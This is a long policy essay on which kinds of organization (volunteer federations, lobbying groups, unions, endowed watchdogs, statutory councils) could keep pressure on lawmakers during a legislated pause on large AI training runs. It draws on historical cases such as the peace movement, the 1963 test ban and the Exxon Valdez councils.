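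Almost all of the experimental evidence covers a few minutes in front of a screen. It can't show whether someone who signed up over children's chatbots, or over fear of extinction, would still attend meetings after three quiet years. The pause groups could find out for little money by randomly showing new visitors a sign-up page about extinction, jobs or children, then recording who was still volunteering a year later. If 10% of one group and 15% of another were still active, about 700 sign-ups for each message would usually be enough to detect the difference. PauseAI UK gained many times that number in a few days in September. It would also have to ask all the recruits to do the same work on the pause itself, since a volunteer who stays only to campaign on chatbots may not help at a renewal vote.

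## What past movements show about which organizations survive a win

Organizations usually take longer to fail than a volunteer takes to quit, so the best evidence about them comes from sociologists who followed older movements for years. Few of those movements had won anything like a pause, but several quickly lost the public's attention, as pause advocates might after a win.

### The peace groups that died as the Cold War ended

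In the most useful study, the sociologist Mary Anna Colwell surveyed American peace groups in 1988, and she and several colleagues surveyed the same groups again in 1992. By then the Berlin Wall had fallen and the Soviet Union had dissolved, so the danger that had drawn many people into these groups seemed to be over.

According to *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994), Colwell drew the survey sample from a national directory of about 7,700 groups. She wrote to all those that had reported a budget of at least $30,000 and to a random 5% of the rest. Replies came from 411 groups, including 56% of the larger groups she wrote to and 43% of the smaller ones. By 1992, 57 of the 411 had closed or stopped working on peace. Another 33 had apparently vanished, since nobody could reach them by phone and the post office returned their mail.

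| Budget in the 1987 directory | Replied in 1988 | Gone by 1992 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 or more | 272 | 39 | 14% |
| Less than $30,000, or not reported | 139 | 51 | 37% |

Overall, 22% of the groups Colwell sampled disappeared, but she had deliberately oversampled the larger ones. If her samples were typical, about 35% of all the groups in the directory disappeared in four years. The $30,000 budget that separated larger groups from smaller ones in 1987 would be nearly $90,000 in 2026. PauseAI UK, which costs about £100,000 a year to run, would count as a larger group, but a chapter run by a few unpaid volunteers would not.

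Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo analyzed the deaths in a 1995 article. Colwell and Bond summarize the finding as groups being more likely to die if they were small, lacked legitimacy (recognition from outsiders as a serious organization) or were adolescent. Adolescence is a risk because a new group can often run for a few years on its founders' energy and first donations before either runs out. PauseAI began in 2023, so it could be about that age if a win came in the late 2020s.

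The factors that protected a group also depended on its type. Small local groups needed a minimum of money and structure. The national groups that survived tended to work on a broad range of peace issues and to avoid public ties that discredited them. This suggests that groups with a single demand are at greater risk. But the broad agenda may not have been what saved the others, because a group that is already secure can more easily take on several issues.

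Among the larger groups, the median budget rose from $85,000 to $110,700 between the surveys, while the median membership fell from 1,500 to 1,000. Inflation explains more than half of the rise in budgets, and the closure of poorer groups may explain some of the rest. Among the small groups, the median budget fell from $6,250 to $2,800 and the median membership from 63 to 45.

### Paid staff and members

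Larger budgets mostly pay for employees, so the advantage of size may partly be an advantage of having staff. In *The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1988), the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg compared 13 organizations in the American abortion-rights movement, which won its main demand in 1973, when the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide. Some of the organizations had professional leaders and written procedures, while volunteers ran others informally.

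Volunteers tended to start the organizations and invent the tactics. But the formal organizations were better at surviving periods when the public had lost interest, because they paid someone to raise money and keep the office open. They also lobbied more, which is easier for people who can attend meetings during working hours. Staggenborg studied only 13 organizations from one movement, so her evidence is stronger on how staff helped than on the size of their effect.

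Formal structure has drawbacks, as Staggenborg found in a 1989 study comparing two women's groups in Chicago. The group that concentrated on stable funding became more centralized, survived and won specific policy changes, but it also narrowed its goals and became slower to adopt new tactics. The more loosely organized group did not last, though it had invented tactics and put new items on the other group's agenda.

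The abortion-rights movement also had determined opponents. According to *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, their activity kept the movement going after its win, and their blockades of abortion clinics in the late 1980s prompted a lot of local activism. A public campaign to repeal a pause might also keep pause advocates active, though quiet requests for exemptions probably would not.

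*Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (Kleidman 1994) compares three American peace campaigns and finds that in each one, staff both helped volunteers and took their place. The Emergency Peace Campaign of 1936 and 1937 had 200 paid staff at its peak and almost 1,700 local chapters, but most chapters were one or two people who helped with events planned at headquarters. Its organizers wanted a short campaign and didn't try to build anything that would last.

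Some advocacy organizations have no members. In *Replacing Members with Managers*, Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner (2011) used a directory of national associations to trace 4,832 organizations concerned with public affairs. Among those that had disappeared, groups with individual members had lasted an average of 21.9 years and groups without members 19.4 years. The median budget was about $319,000 for groups without members, compared with $100,000 for those with them.

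Since this calculation leaves out every organization that still existed, it can't show whether having members helped a group last. At most, it casts doubt on the idea that a well-funded office without members is clearly safer. The two kinds of group also seem to support each other. Walker and colleagues found that people in the peace movement founded more memberless organizations when there were more membership groups. Professional advocates may therefore need a volunteer movement around them even if they never recruit anyone themselves.

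Researchers know little about how much professional staff protect a group from closing. In *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, Kim (2012) criticized most earlier work for describing these staff or measuring their effect on a group's activities, while rarely studying systematically whether the group survived.

### Local ties

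Pause groups recruit heavily through friendships and existing organizations, which usually helps a group start but may be less useful for keeping it going. *Strategy matters* (Edwards and McCarthy, 2004) studied which local chapters of Mothers Against Drunk Driving survived over a short period. Chapters were more likely to survive if they had a patron at the start, such as a donor or a sponsoring organization, and if they had many weak ties, meaning loose connections to people across their community.

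Chapters were less likely to persist if they had grown out of an existing group or if their leaders already knew one another from civic work. This may be because the people involved had somewhere else to go. A parent who joined with the rest of a school committee can drop the new cause and still see the same friends on the committee. If so, a union or church that brings in fifty volunteers together could also withdraw them all at once.

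Close ties among leaders were sometimes a disadvantage, but they helped the chapters that put little emphasis on aiding the victims of drunk drivers. The results may not carry over to a movement whose members haven't suffered a comparable personal loss, and the study covered only the short term.

Money also mattered over a longer period. In *Legitimacy, strategy, and resources in the survival of community-based organizations*, Walker and McCarthy followed a set of groups from 1990 to 2004 that organize people on low and moderate incomes. They concluded that raising resources was the surest way to survive. Belonging to a regional or national network also helped, mainly by bringing in resources. PauseAI UK's reliance on the federation's money fits this pattern.

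### Surviving without keeping up the pressure

All these studies count a group as a success if it still exists. To hold up after winning a pause, an advocacy group would also have to keep pressing for the same goal, which many surviving groups don't do.

The suffrage movement shows two ways to carry on after a complete win. When American women gained the constitutional right to vote in 1920, the largest suffrage organization gave way to the League of Women Voters, which turned to educating voters and still exists. The smaller National Woman's Party made an equal rights amendment its new demand and campaigned for it for decades with few members. *The pitfalls of winning* (2010) traces two movements' periodicals from 1910 to 1930 and finds that single-issue organizations reacted faster to changes in the political climate. A pause group could likewise act quickly when a threat appears, but it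 could also lose members quickly once the threat seems to have passed.

Changing purpose is a difficult way to survive a win. Some theorists argue that a group that changes its core strategy takes on the risks of a new group, because it has to find supporters and establish routines again. In a 1999 study of national women's and racial minority organizations between 1955 and 1985, Debra Minkoff found that such changes depended on both the organization itself and the political and financial conditions around it. Groups rarely change their basic form. More than 96% of the organizations that Walker and colleagues traced either had members throughout or never had any.

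The peace surveys show that a group can keep its name while its goals and activities change a lot. In 1988, both the larger and the smaller groups ranked eliminating nuclear weapons among their three most important goals. In 1992, neither did, and the groups had also become less active in Congress.

| What groups did | Larger, 1988 | Larger, 1992 | Smaller, 1988 | Smaller, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
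| Visited members of Congress | 70% | 52% | 63% | 42% |
| Followed arms control bills | 62% | 43% | 57% | 42% |
| Testified to Congress | 27% | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| Helped draft national laws | 17% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Took part in a rally | 70% | 57% | 72% | 69% |
| Took part in a boycott | 37% | 36% | 43% | 45% |

The table probably understates how much the surviving groups slowed down. The 1988 columns include groups that later died, which may already have been less active. The 1992 columns cover only groups willing to fill in a 20-page questionnaire, since the researchers sent the rest a one-page version.

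Peace groups' legislative work, the kind a pause would need most, fell sharply, while their boycotts held steady. Some of this decline was reasonable, because arms treaties were making progress and the groups had less to oppose. But nuclear weapons still existed, and Congress continued to decide how much to spend on them.

*Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* (Marullo et al., 1996) used the same surveys to study how the groups described their cause. It found that they had moved from specific demands, such as a nuclear freeze, to broader and more radical accounts of what was wrong with the world. The researchers saw this as a way to keep committed activists when the wider public had lost interest. A pause group that did the same might keep its best volunteers but become less persuasive to a congressional budget committee.

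### SANE after the 1963 test ban

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) is the closest historical match to a pause group that wins. It began in 1957, when Americans feared fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear tests. By mid-1958, it had about 25,000 members, according to EBSCO. Its founders had planned a small lobbying and publicity operation, but local activists set up 175 chapters. Kleidman assumes each had 20 to 40 activists, which would make 3,500 to 7,000 in total. SANE never had more than 12 paid staff, and its largest annual budget was worth about $2.4 million in 2026 money, several times what PauseAI US expected to spend in its latest reported year.

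In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground. The antinuclear group SANE had wanted to end the arms race, so the treaty met only part of its demands, but it removed the fallout that worried most people.

SANE then lost chapters, activists and influence, and Kleidman writes that a few paid staff and a handful of volunteer chapters kept it alive. It is unclear how much income it lost. EBSCO describes the treaty as speeding up a decline that was already under way. Membership had suffered in 1960, when a senator alleged that communists had infiltrated SANE and many activists quit over its leaders' timid response. SANE turned to opposing the Vietnam War partly to find new members and money, but the choice divided it badly, whereas a wider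 mission seems to have helped the national peace groups of the 1980s.

Other groups did worse. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded (Boyer 1984, *From Activism to Apathy*). Boyer also cites polls in which the share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. Those years also included the Cuban missile crisis and the easing of tension after it, so the treaty explains only part of the drop.

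Meanwhile, the arms race continued. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament* quotes Boyer's finding that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison is a little unfair because the United States didn't test for nearly three of the earlier five years. But the treaty clearly did not slow weapons development much, and some of the underground explosions were fifty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023), the historian Lawrence Wittner links the loss of public pressure to the fact that fallout was no longer a major public worry. The last American test took place in 1992, 29 years after the treaty.

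A pause on large training runs could make AI development less visible to the public, much as Americans stopped hearing about fallout after the 1963 test ban. Research on smaller models would continue, but the public would see no new frontier models.

Some local work did continue. Volunteers in St. Louis had been collecting children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* reports that they gathered 300,000 teeth between 1958 and 1970, so the project ran for seven years after the treaty. Dentists, librarians and school officials helped spread the word, and parents could contribute by mailing in a tooth. The project produced a scientific record that didn't depend on the government's measurements.

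The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is still in force and has outlasted most of the organizations that campaigned for it, but it was unusually easy to defend. It had no end date, and weapons designers who disliked it could continue their work underground. Other countries could also detect the fallout if someone broke it. A training run leaves no such trace, and an AI company would have more to gain from breaking a pause than a weapons laboratory would have had from testing above ground.

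SANE did little to stop underground testing in the 1960s, but its survival proved useful two decades later, when it took in what was left of a much larger movement. In the early 1980s, a new campaign to freeze the production of nuclear weapons built about 1,800 chapters, with at least 45,000 volunteers. It shrank after the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983 and President Reagan won reelection the next year. Its national organization merged with SANE in 1987, and the combined group took the name Peace Action in 1993.

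### What happened when the MacArthur Foundation left

By the 2010s, professional organizations did most American work on nuclear policy, and they depended more on large grants than on mass participation. Many relied on the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that it gave $460 million over three decades, then another $100 million, or about $17 million a year, between 2015 and 2020. It was the largest foundation left in the field, and by one rough estimate its departure would halve philanthropic funding for nuclear security.

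At the end of 2020, the MacArthur Foundation decided to stop funding nuclear security work. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that it announced the change in early 2021 and planned to end its funding in 2023. Grantees had between two and three years to prepare, and the foundation spent about $30 million more in that time. By comparison, PauseAI had only enough money for about four months in mid-2026.

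MacArthur left because it no longer saw how to reach its goal, not because its grantees had won or because it thought their work was bad. In 2015, it had set out to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate stockpiles by 2025. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* says the board saw evidence that the grantees were having an effect in many areas but "no longer a line of sight" to the goal. The association had received MacArthur money, so it had reason to stress the grantees' effect. A foundation that funded the defense of a pause could lose patience in a similar way, because its board would have no new progress to show each year.

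The loss was smaller than the foundation's past giving suggests, because new funders replaced some of the money. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even with the new funders. She also thought that filling the gap would not be enough, because the field had too little money to begin with.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews that evaluators working for the foundation held with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. It focuses partly on ten organizations that the foundation considered essential to the field, which had shared $12.8 million in flexible final grants. Nearly half had found at least some replacement money. Most still worried about whether they could keep working as before, and a couple described their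 organization or the field as in crisis. Some grantees also said that the women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions.

The interviews ended only months after the grants did, too soon to show which organizations would close. Grantees may also have held back criticism of a foundation that had supported them for years. But even with a long warning and a large final payment, more than half of the ten had not replaced any of the money. The evaluators also noted that the field had not built public support for its policies. These organizations had few members, so they could not easily turn to small donors when their largest donor left.

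Staff at the foundation told the evaluators that a funder should plan for a program's end from the start and be clear about it. Before a win, a pause group could likewise ask its donors how long they would fund the defense of the pause and how much notice they would give before stopping.

### Movements that had a halt to renew

These studies provide limited evidence. Researchers can't assign staff to one group and volunteers to another to see which lasts, so they compare groups that already differ in many other ways. Capable leaders may attract money, hire staff and keep a group alive, which would make the staff look more useful than they were. The research is also mostly American. *The Organizational Demography of Japanese Environmentalism* (2016) notes that the only surveys its authors knew of that covered a whole movement, from small local groups to national ones, were of the US peace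 movement. Almost none of the movements studied had to defend a temporary halt.

The nearest example came before the 1963 treaty. In late 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated. A year later, 77% of Americans wanted the halt to continue, according to Boyer. In May 1960, thousands filled Madison Square Garden for a SANE rally, and 5,000 marched to the United Nations afterward. But National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure to resume on both sides, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, less than three years after the halt began. The United States followed two weeks later. American campaigners had public support and a growing organization, but no influence over the Soviet decision.

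A later halt has lasted much longer with far less support. In 1992, Congress stopped American nuclear tests for nine months. President Clinton extended the halt, and his successors kept to it, although the peace movement had just lost perhaps a third of its organizations. Other nuclear powers were also stopping, and the weapons laboratories received billions of dollars to study their bombs with computers instead, so the people best placed to demand more tests had less need of them. Pause advocates could try something similar by paying AI companies' researchers to work on safety, though the companies' shareholders would still want new models.

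Even this halt could be reversed. Waging Nonviolence's *American peace movement we need today* (December 2025) reported that leaders were considering a return to testing after 30 years, at a time when American peace groups had little reach among the wider public.

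## Which kinds of organization could keep up pressure during a pause

Defending a pause would probably take several kinds of organization, because no single kind combines steady money, technical skill and people who will turn out when asked. Volunteer federations, professional lobbying groups, super PACs and umbrella coalitions all depend on gifts, which tend to shrink once a cause looks won, while unions are funded by dues. An endowment could support a watchdog, and the pause law itself could create a council of outsiders with a guaranteed budget, but AI has no full example of either yet.

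### Groups that depend on gifts

After winning a pause, PauseAI, the main volunteer federation, would have to run on dues, unpaid time and whatever its few large donors still gave. A commenter on the appeal by da Rui and Fournes said the local chapters were mostly self-sufficient but relied on central coordination. If the central team ran out of money, a chapter in Lyon, for example, could keep meeting, but it might not hear that a committee in Washington was about to cut the budget for the pause's inspectors.

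PauseAI has a rapid-response system that briefs volunteers on breaking news. By mid-2026 it had used the system once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. During a pause, it could also use the system to warn them about an exemption or a budget cut, and they could then visit legislators and question candidates. They would act because they feared what might follow the pause. PauseAI would fail gradually, as organizers left and nobody replaced them.

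Da Rui and Fournes place PauseAI in a scheme by the activist Bill Moyer, who thought a lasting movement needs four roles. Citizens treat the concern as normal, organizers build the movement, reformers draft policy, and rebels force the issue onto the public agenda. He also thought movements tend to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others. The scheme is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and it has no obvious place for someone who checks whether a company obeys the law.

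A professional lobbying group could do more of the work after a win. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has staff whose job would include commenting on draft rules, objecting to exemptions and following the budget through committee. But their salaries would depend on foundations and wealthy donors, who can lose interest. The Center for AI Policy, a smaller Washington lobbying group, closed in 2025. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* attributes the closure partly to hiring mistakes and partly to funders who favored research and held advocacy to too high a standard. The essay is partly an appeal for donations to similar groups, so its author had reason to stress the funders' share of the blame.

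A lobbying group can also fail by losing its staff, even if it still has money. The new regulator and the AI companies would both want to hire people who understood the rules, and the companies could pay them several times what the group does.

Election money is less scarce. Public First runs the largest super PAC network on the safety side, and Gage reports that Anthropic has given Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million. A super PAC can save money between elections, reward legislators who defend the pause and oppose those who don't. But it can't inspect anything, and its donors may stop giving if the industry stops spending.

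Leicht warns that heavy spending by one visible group attracts opponents, who can derail that group's efforts for a fraction of the cost. This would be a problem at a vote on renewing the pause. If Anthropic's money paid for advertisements supporting renewal, opponents could call the pause a scheme to protect whichever company was ahead when training stopped.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is the closest example of an umbrella coalition. Foundations would probably have to pay for its staff, and its members would give their time only while it helped their own work. ARI and the AI Whistleblowers Initiative are both members, so the coalition could pass a warning from an employee to people able to act on it. It could also get members to agree on which changes none of them would support. But few of its 50 or more members were founded to defend a training limit, and a coalition can keep issuing statements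 long after its members have stopped doing anything.

### Unions

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has about 1.8 million members and would keep collecting dues whether or not AI was in the news. If 1% of its members called or visited their representative in the week of a vote on renewing the pause, that would be 18,000 people, or an average of about 40 per House district, though members aren't spread evenly. Unions have so far endorsed AI protests more readily than they have sent members to them, but strikes show that they can turn people out when members' own jobs are at stake.

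A union would therefore need the law to benefit its members. Sanders's data-center moratorium bill is meant to do this for construction workers. It would require builders of new AI data centers to use union labor, pay prevailing wages and hire registered apprentices (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). A pause law could give teachers a similar stake if it had the new regulator review AI products that schools buy. The AFT could then defend the regulator's budget as part of its ordinary lobbying.

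The American Federation of Teachers would be poorly placed to detect an illegal training run. It also supports Democrats in nearly all of its political work, so its endorsement could put off Republicans. If it failed, it would most likely be because it accepted a separate deal on classroom AI and left the training limit to others.

### A watchdog with an endowment

The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has already tried to enforce an AI safety law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety plans they publish. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its plan. Within about a week, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that the plan required at that level (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated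 California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. It conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The Midas Project needed only public documents and careful readers to raise the question. That method would work against a company that broke its published plan, but not against one that trained a model in secret. The group also couldn't take OpenAI to court itself, because SB 53 leaves penalties to the attorney general. Critics of OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a more ordinary company also had to rely on the attorney general. In *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations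 asked him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Six months later, he let the restructuring go ahead with conditions.

Companies can also impose high legal costs on small critics. Fortune (2025) reported that Encode, a nonprofit with three staff, had accused OpenAI of intimidation. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI had served subpoenas on Encode and the Midas Project, demanding their records. OpenAI's head of mission alignment wrote that "this doesn't seem great". A larger organization could leave such a demand to its lawyers and continue its other work.

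An endowment could pay for a watchdog with engineers and litigators. If the watchdog cost $4 million a year, it would need about $100 million to operate indefinitely by spending 4% of the endowment each year. But a pause may not last indefinitely, and $40 million, the amount Anthropic has given to Public First, would cover ten years even with no investment returns. The watchdog should hold few AI shares, because a pause could lower their value and shrink its funding when it is needed.

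FLI has the money to keep up pressure during a pause, but it mainly campaigns and makes grants. A new watchdog would have a continuing reason to act, because monitoring the pause would be its only purpose. But its independence could become a weakness, since no donor or member could cut its income if it became timid or did very little.

### A council that the law creates

The best models for a permanent outside council are the citizens' councils that Congress set up to watch the oil industry in Alaska's Prince William Sound and Cook Inlet. Congress created them through the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil in Prince William Sound in March 1989. In the findings printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, Congress noted that many people thought complacency among companies and regulators had contributed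 to the spill.

The law's basic design gives the Prince William Sound council 13 voting seats. Six go to commercial fishing, fish farming, Alaska Native groups, environmentalists, recreation and tourism, and the other seven go to local governments. The council reviews spill plans, observes drills and can do its own research. Federal agencies must consult it before making important decisions about the terminal. The council lasts as long as the Trans-Alaska Pipeline operates.

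The council that serves the sound is a slightly older nonprofit, which the law accepts in place of the basic design. The council's own *About the Council* says it signed a contract in February 1990 with Alyeska, the company that runs the pipeline. The contract guarantees the council's yearly funding and its independence for as long as oil flows. *Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council Recertification* puts the payment at $3.6 million a year.

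Much of the work is tedious. PWSRCAC's *Long Range Planning* budgets $105,000 for reviewing spill plans in 2026 and proposes that this project not have to compete with others for money. An AI council would need similar patience to read training plans and inspection reports year after year.

The sound has not had another spill of that size, but the same law also phased in double-hulled tankers, so it is hard to tell how much the council helped. Its members also have a more direct interest than an AI council's would, since fishermen near the terminal would suffer first from a spill. Another part of the U.S. Code requires the president to certify the arrangement every year, so the council could lose its role if a hostile president refused.

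AI has no equivalent. Sanders and Casar mention no seats for unions, parents or pause groups on their bill's advisory board.

### How the seven forms compare

In the table, E marks a rating based mainly on evidence about the named example or a close equivalent, and J marks a judgment.

| Form and nearest example | Income that outlasts the win | Continuing stake | Detecting violations | Turnout at a renewal vote | Standing with both parties |
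|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer federation (PauseAI) | Poor (E) | Fair (J) | Poor (J) | Fair (E) | Fair (J) |
| Professional lobbying group (ARI) | Fair (E) | Fair (J) | Fair (J) | Poor (J) | Fair (J) |
| Super PAC (Public First's network) | Fair (E) | Poor (J) | Poor (J) | Fair (J) | Fair (E) |
| Umbrella coalition (Pro-Human AI Coalition) | Fair (J) | Poor (J) | Fair (J) | Poor (E) | Fair (J) |
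| Union (AFT) | Good (E) | Fair (E) | Poor (J) | Good (E) | Poor (E) |
| Endowed watchdog (Midas Project, if it had an endowment) | Good (J) | Good (J) | Fair (E) | Poor (J) | Fair (J) |
| Council created by law (the Alaskan council) | Good (E) | Fair (J) | Fair (J) | Poor (J) | Good (E) |

Twenty-two of the 35 ratings are judgments, and other people could reasonably rate several of them differently. For example, the council is rated as having good standing with both parties because it has kept its role under presidents of both, but a council for AI might be much more divisive.

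No kind of organization does well on all five tests, partly because some of the strengths conflict. People join unions for reasons other than the pause, which makes unions large and rich but also gives them other goals and ties to a political party. A watchdog with an endowment can stay focused on the pause because it doesn't have to please members, but it also has no members to lobby Congress.

The most useful pair is probably a watchdog and a union. The watchdog could tell the union which company had broken which rule, and the union could get thousands of people to complain. They would still need an ally that Republicans trusted, such as a network of churches. A council and a union would have better standing with both parties but less reason to keep watching the training limit.

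Of the possible pairs, pause advocates could put together a volunteer federation and a lobbying group soonest. On every test, at least one of the two rates fair or better. The lobbyists would know which committee mattered that week, and the volunteers would live in its members' districts. But both organizations would need donors and could lose them at the same time.

None of the seven kinds of organization is good at detecting violations of a pause, because outsiders have no right to see a company's chip records, and only a law could give them that right.

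### Terms that would give advocates a continuing role

#### Renewal dates

A renewal date gives supporters a reason to reassemble, but if Congress does nothing, the pause ends. This happened to the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The program required companies holding dangerous chemicals to write security plans, which federal inspectors checked. Congress had extended it four times with support from both parties, but it expired as the Senate left for its summer recess, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*.

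In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the CFATS program again. Two days before the deadline, opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to take up the House bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky argued that the program burdened businesses and overlapped with other rules. The Senate left for its summer recess, and the program expired.

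After its chemical security program expired, CISA could no longer inspect sites, make companies report their chemicals or require them to follow their security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. Congress let the program expire even though the industry's own trade associations had asked for renewal, and about 3,300 high-risk sites were affected, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. In September 2026, GAO's *Chemical Security* recommended that the government offer these sites voluntary checks of workers for terrorist ties, which suggests that the mandatory program had still not returned.

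A pause would face much stronger opposition than the law on chemical companies did. Those companies wanted their law renewed, but many AI companies would want the pause to end, and they would only need to delay a vote on renewing it.

Renewal also gives individual legislators something to bargain with. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats. By October 2026 its long-term renewal had stalled because Paul, who now chairs the responsible Senate committee, wanted it to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities want the protections extended through 2035, but that a stopgap keeps them in force only until December 11. A pause might likewise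 survive through a series of short extensions, with someone asking for an exemption each time.

Sanders's data-center bill has the opposite default. Its moratorium lasts until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates" it, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That default is far safer for advocates, but it would make a pause harder to pass, and supporters might drift away without an expiry date to prepare for.

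Congress could have the pause continue unless it voted to end it, and guarantee such a vote every three years. It would have to make the vote hard to avoid, because it has mostly ignored the National Emergencies Act's requirement to consider every six months whether to end each national emergency.

#### Public compliance reports

SB 53 shows how useful published plans can be, since the Midas Project could not have made its complaint without one. But a law that makes companies follow their own plans rewards them for writing vague ones. A pause law could avoid this by specifying what companies must report, such as how many advanced chips they own, where the chips are and what they ran. Sanders's data-center bill would have the Department of Energy collect and publish data on AI data centers. Publishing too much detail could help foreign spies or thieves find the chips, so some details might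 have to go only to inspectors and a few cleared outsiders.

#### Rights to sue

The Clean Water Act of 1972 lets people whose interests a polluter has harmed sue the polluter if the government does not act. They must usually give 60 days' notice, and the court can make a losing polluter pay their legal costs. Many American environmental groups have used these suits to keep enforcing the law under administrations that showed little interest in it.

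Copying the Clean Water Act's rules on citizen suits word for word would work badly for AI. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that citizens can't use the act to sue over violations that are entirely in the past, and they must give 60 days' notice before suing. A large company could finish an illegal training run in about two weeks, long before the notice period ended. A pause law would have to allow suits over finished runs and let courts order the company to delete the model.

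Federal courts require people who bring citizen suits to show that they have suffered a concrete injury. A fisherman can point to a polluted river, but an illegal model might not have hurt anyone yet. Companies could also use citizen suits to harass rivals, and one badly argued case could narrow the law for everyone.

Employees may be better placed to enforce a pause, since they would know about an illegal training run and would suffer a concrete loss if their employer fired them for reporting it. Senator Charles Grassley introduced a bill to protect them in May 2025. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they could complain to the Department of Labor, sue in federal court if it failed to act, and win back their jobs with double back pay. The bill shows no progress since its introduction.

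#### Protected inspection budgets

Congress can make a regulator's budget less dependent on yearly spending fights by letting it charge the companies it regulates. In 2016 it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wider power to charge companies for reviewing chemicals, but only for ten years. A stopgap spending law extended that power in September 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). A protected budget can therefore have its own expiry date, which advocates could easily overlook while defending the pause.

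Fees for reviewing new models would bring in almost nothing during a pause, because companies would not be training large ones. A yearly fee on chips would be steadier. If American companies owned five million advanced chips, a $10 fee on each would raise $50 million a year for inspections.

A president can also deprive an agency of money when Congress doesn't set its budget each year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve. In February 2025 its new acting head declined to request the next installment, and that summer Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

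#### Seats for outside groups

The Oil Pollution Act creates councils on which each interest has its own seat, and it requires agencies to consult them early. A pause law could copy both provisions. However, the councils can only give advice, and the Act bars them from suing anyone except over a contract. Pause advocates who accepted such seats would want to keep a separate organization that could go to court.

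Federal advisory boards generally end after two years unless the law that creates them provides otherwise. If Congress passed a three-year pause without setting a term for its advisory board, the board could end a year before the renewal vote.

### A three-year pause, month by month

Suppose a president signs a pause into law on July 1, 2027, and it expires on June 30, 2030, unless Congress renews it. The law provides for public reports, a right to sue and an outside council. Month 12 is June 2028, month 24 is June 2029 and month 36 is June 2030.

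| Form | Month 1 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer federation | Gives new members jobs that will still exist after the win | Asks candidates to promise renewal | Introduces itself to new legislators and trains new organizers | Sends constituents to undecided legislators |
| Lobbying group | Comments on draft rules | Defends the inspectors' second budget | Finds sponsors from both parties for renewal | Counts votes and resists last-minute exemptions |
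| Super PAC | Collects multi-year pledges | Spends on the coming election | Publicizes how legislators voted on funding | Names whom it will support or oppose in November |
| Umbrella coalition | Gets members to sign a list of unacceptable changes | Answers the first proposed exemptions together | Finds out which members have made their own deals | Brings remaining members behind one bill |
| Union | Seeks a say in the new regulator's reviews | Prepares a resolution for its convention | Adds renewal to its regular lobbying | Asks members to call and visit |
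| Endowed watchdog | Sets up a safe channel for whistleblowers | Compares companies' reports with other records | Sues over any serious breach | Publishes a full compliance record |
| Council created by law | Waits for appointments | Reviews the first year of inspections | Checks whether the safety conditions are closer | Advises Congress on renewal |

The most important election for renewal comes in November 2028 (month 17), when voters choose the House that will decide on it, a third of the Senate, and a president who could veto it. A super PAC that saved all its money for month 36 would be too late to change who votes on renewal. It could only threaten to spend against legislators in the midterms five months later.

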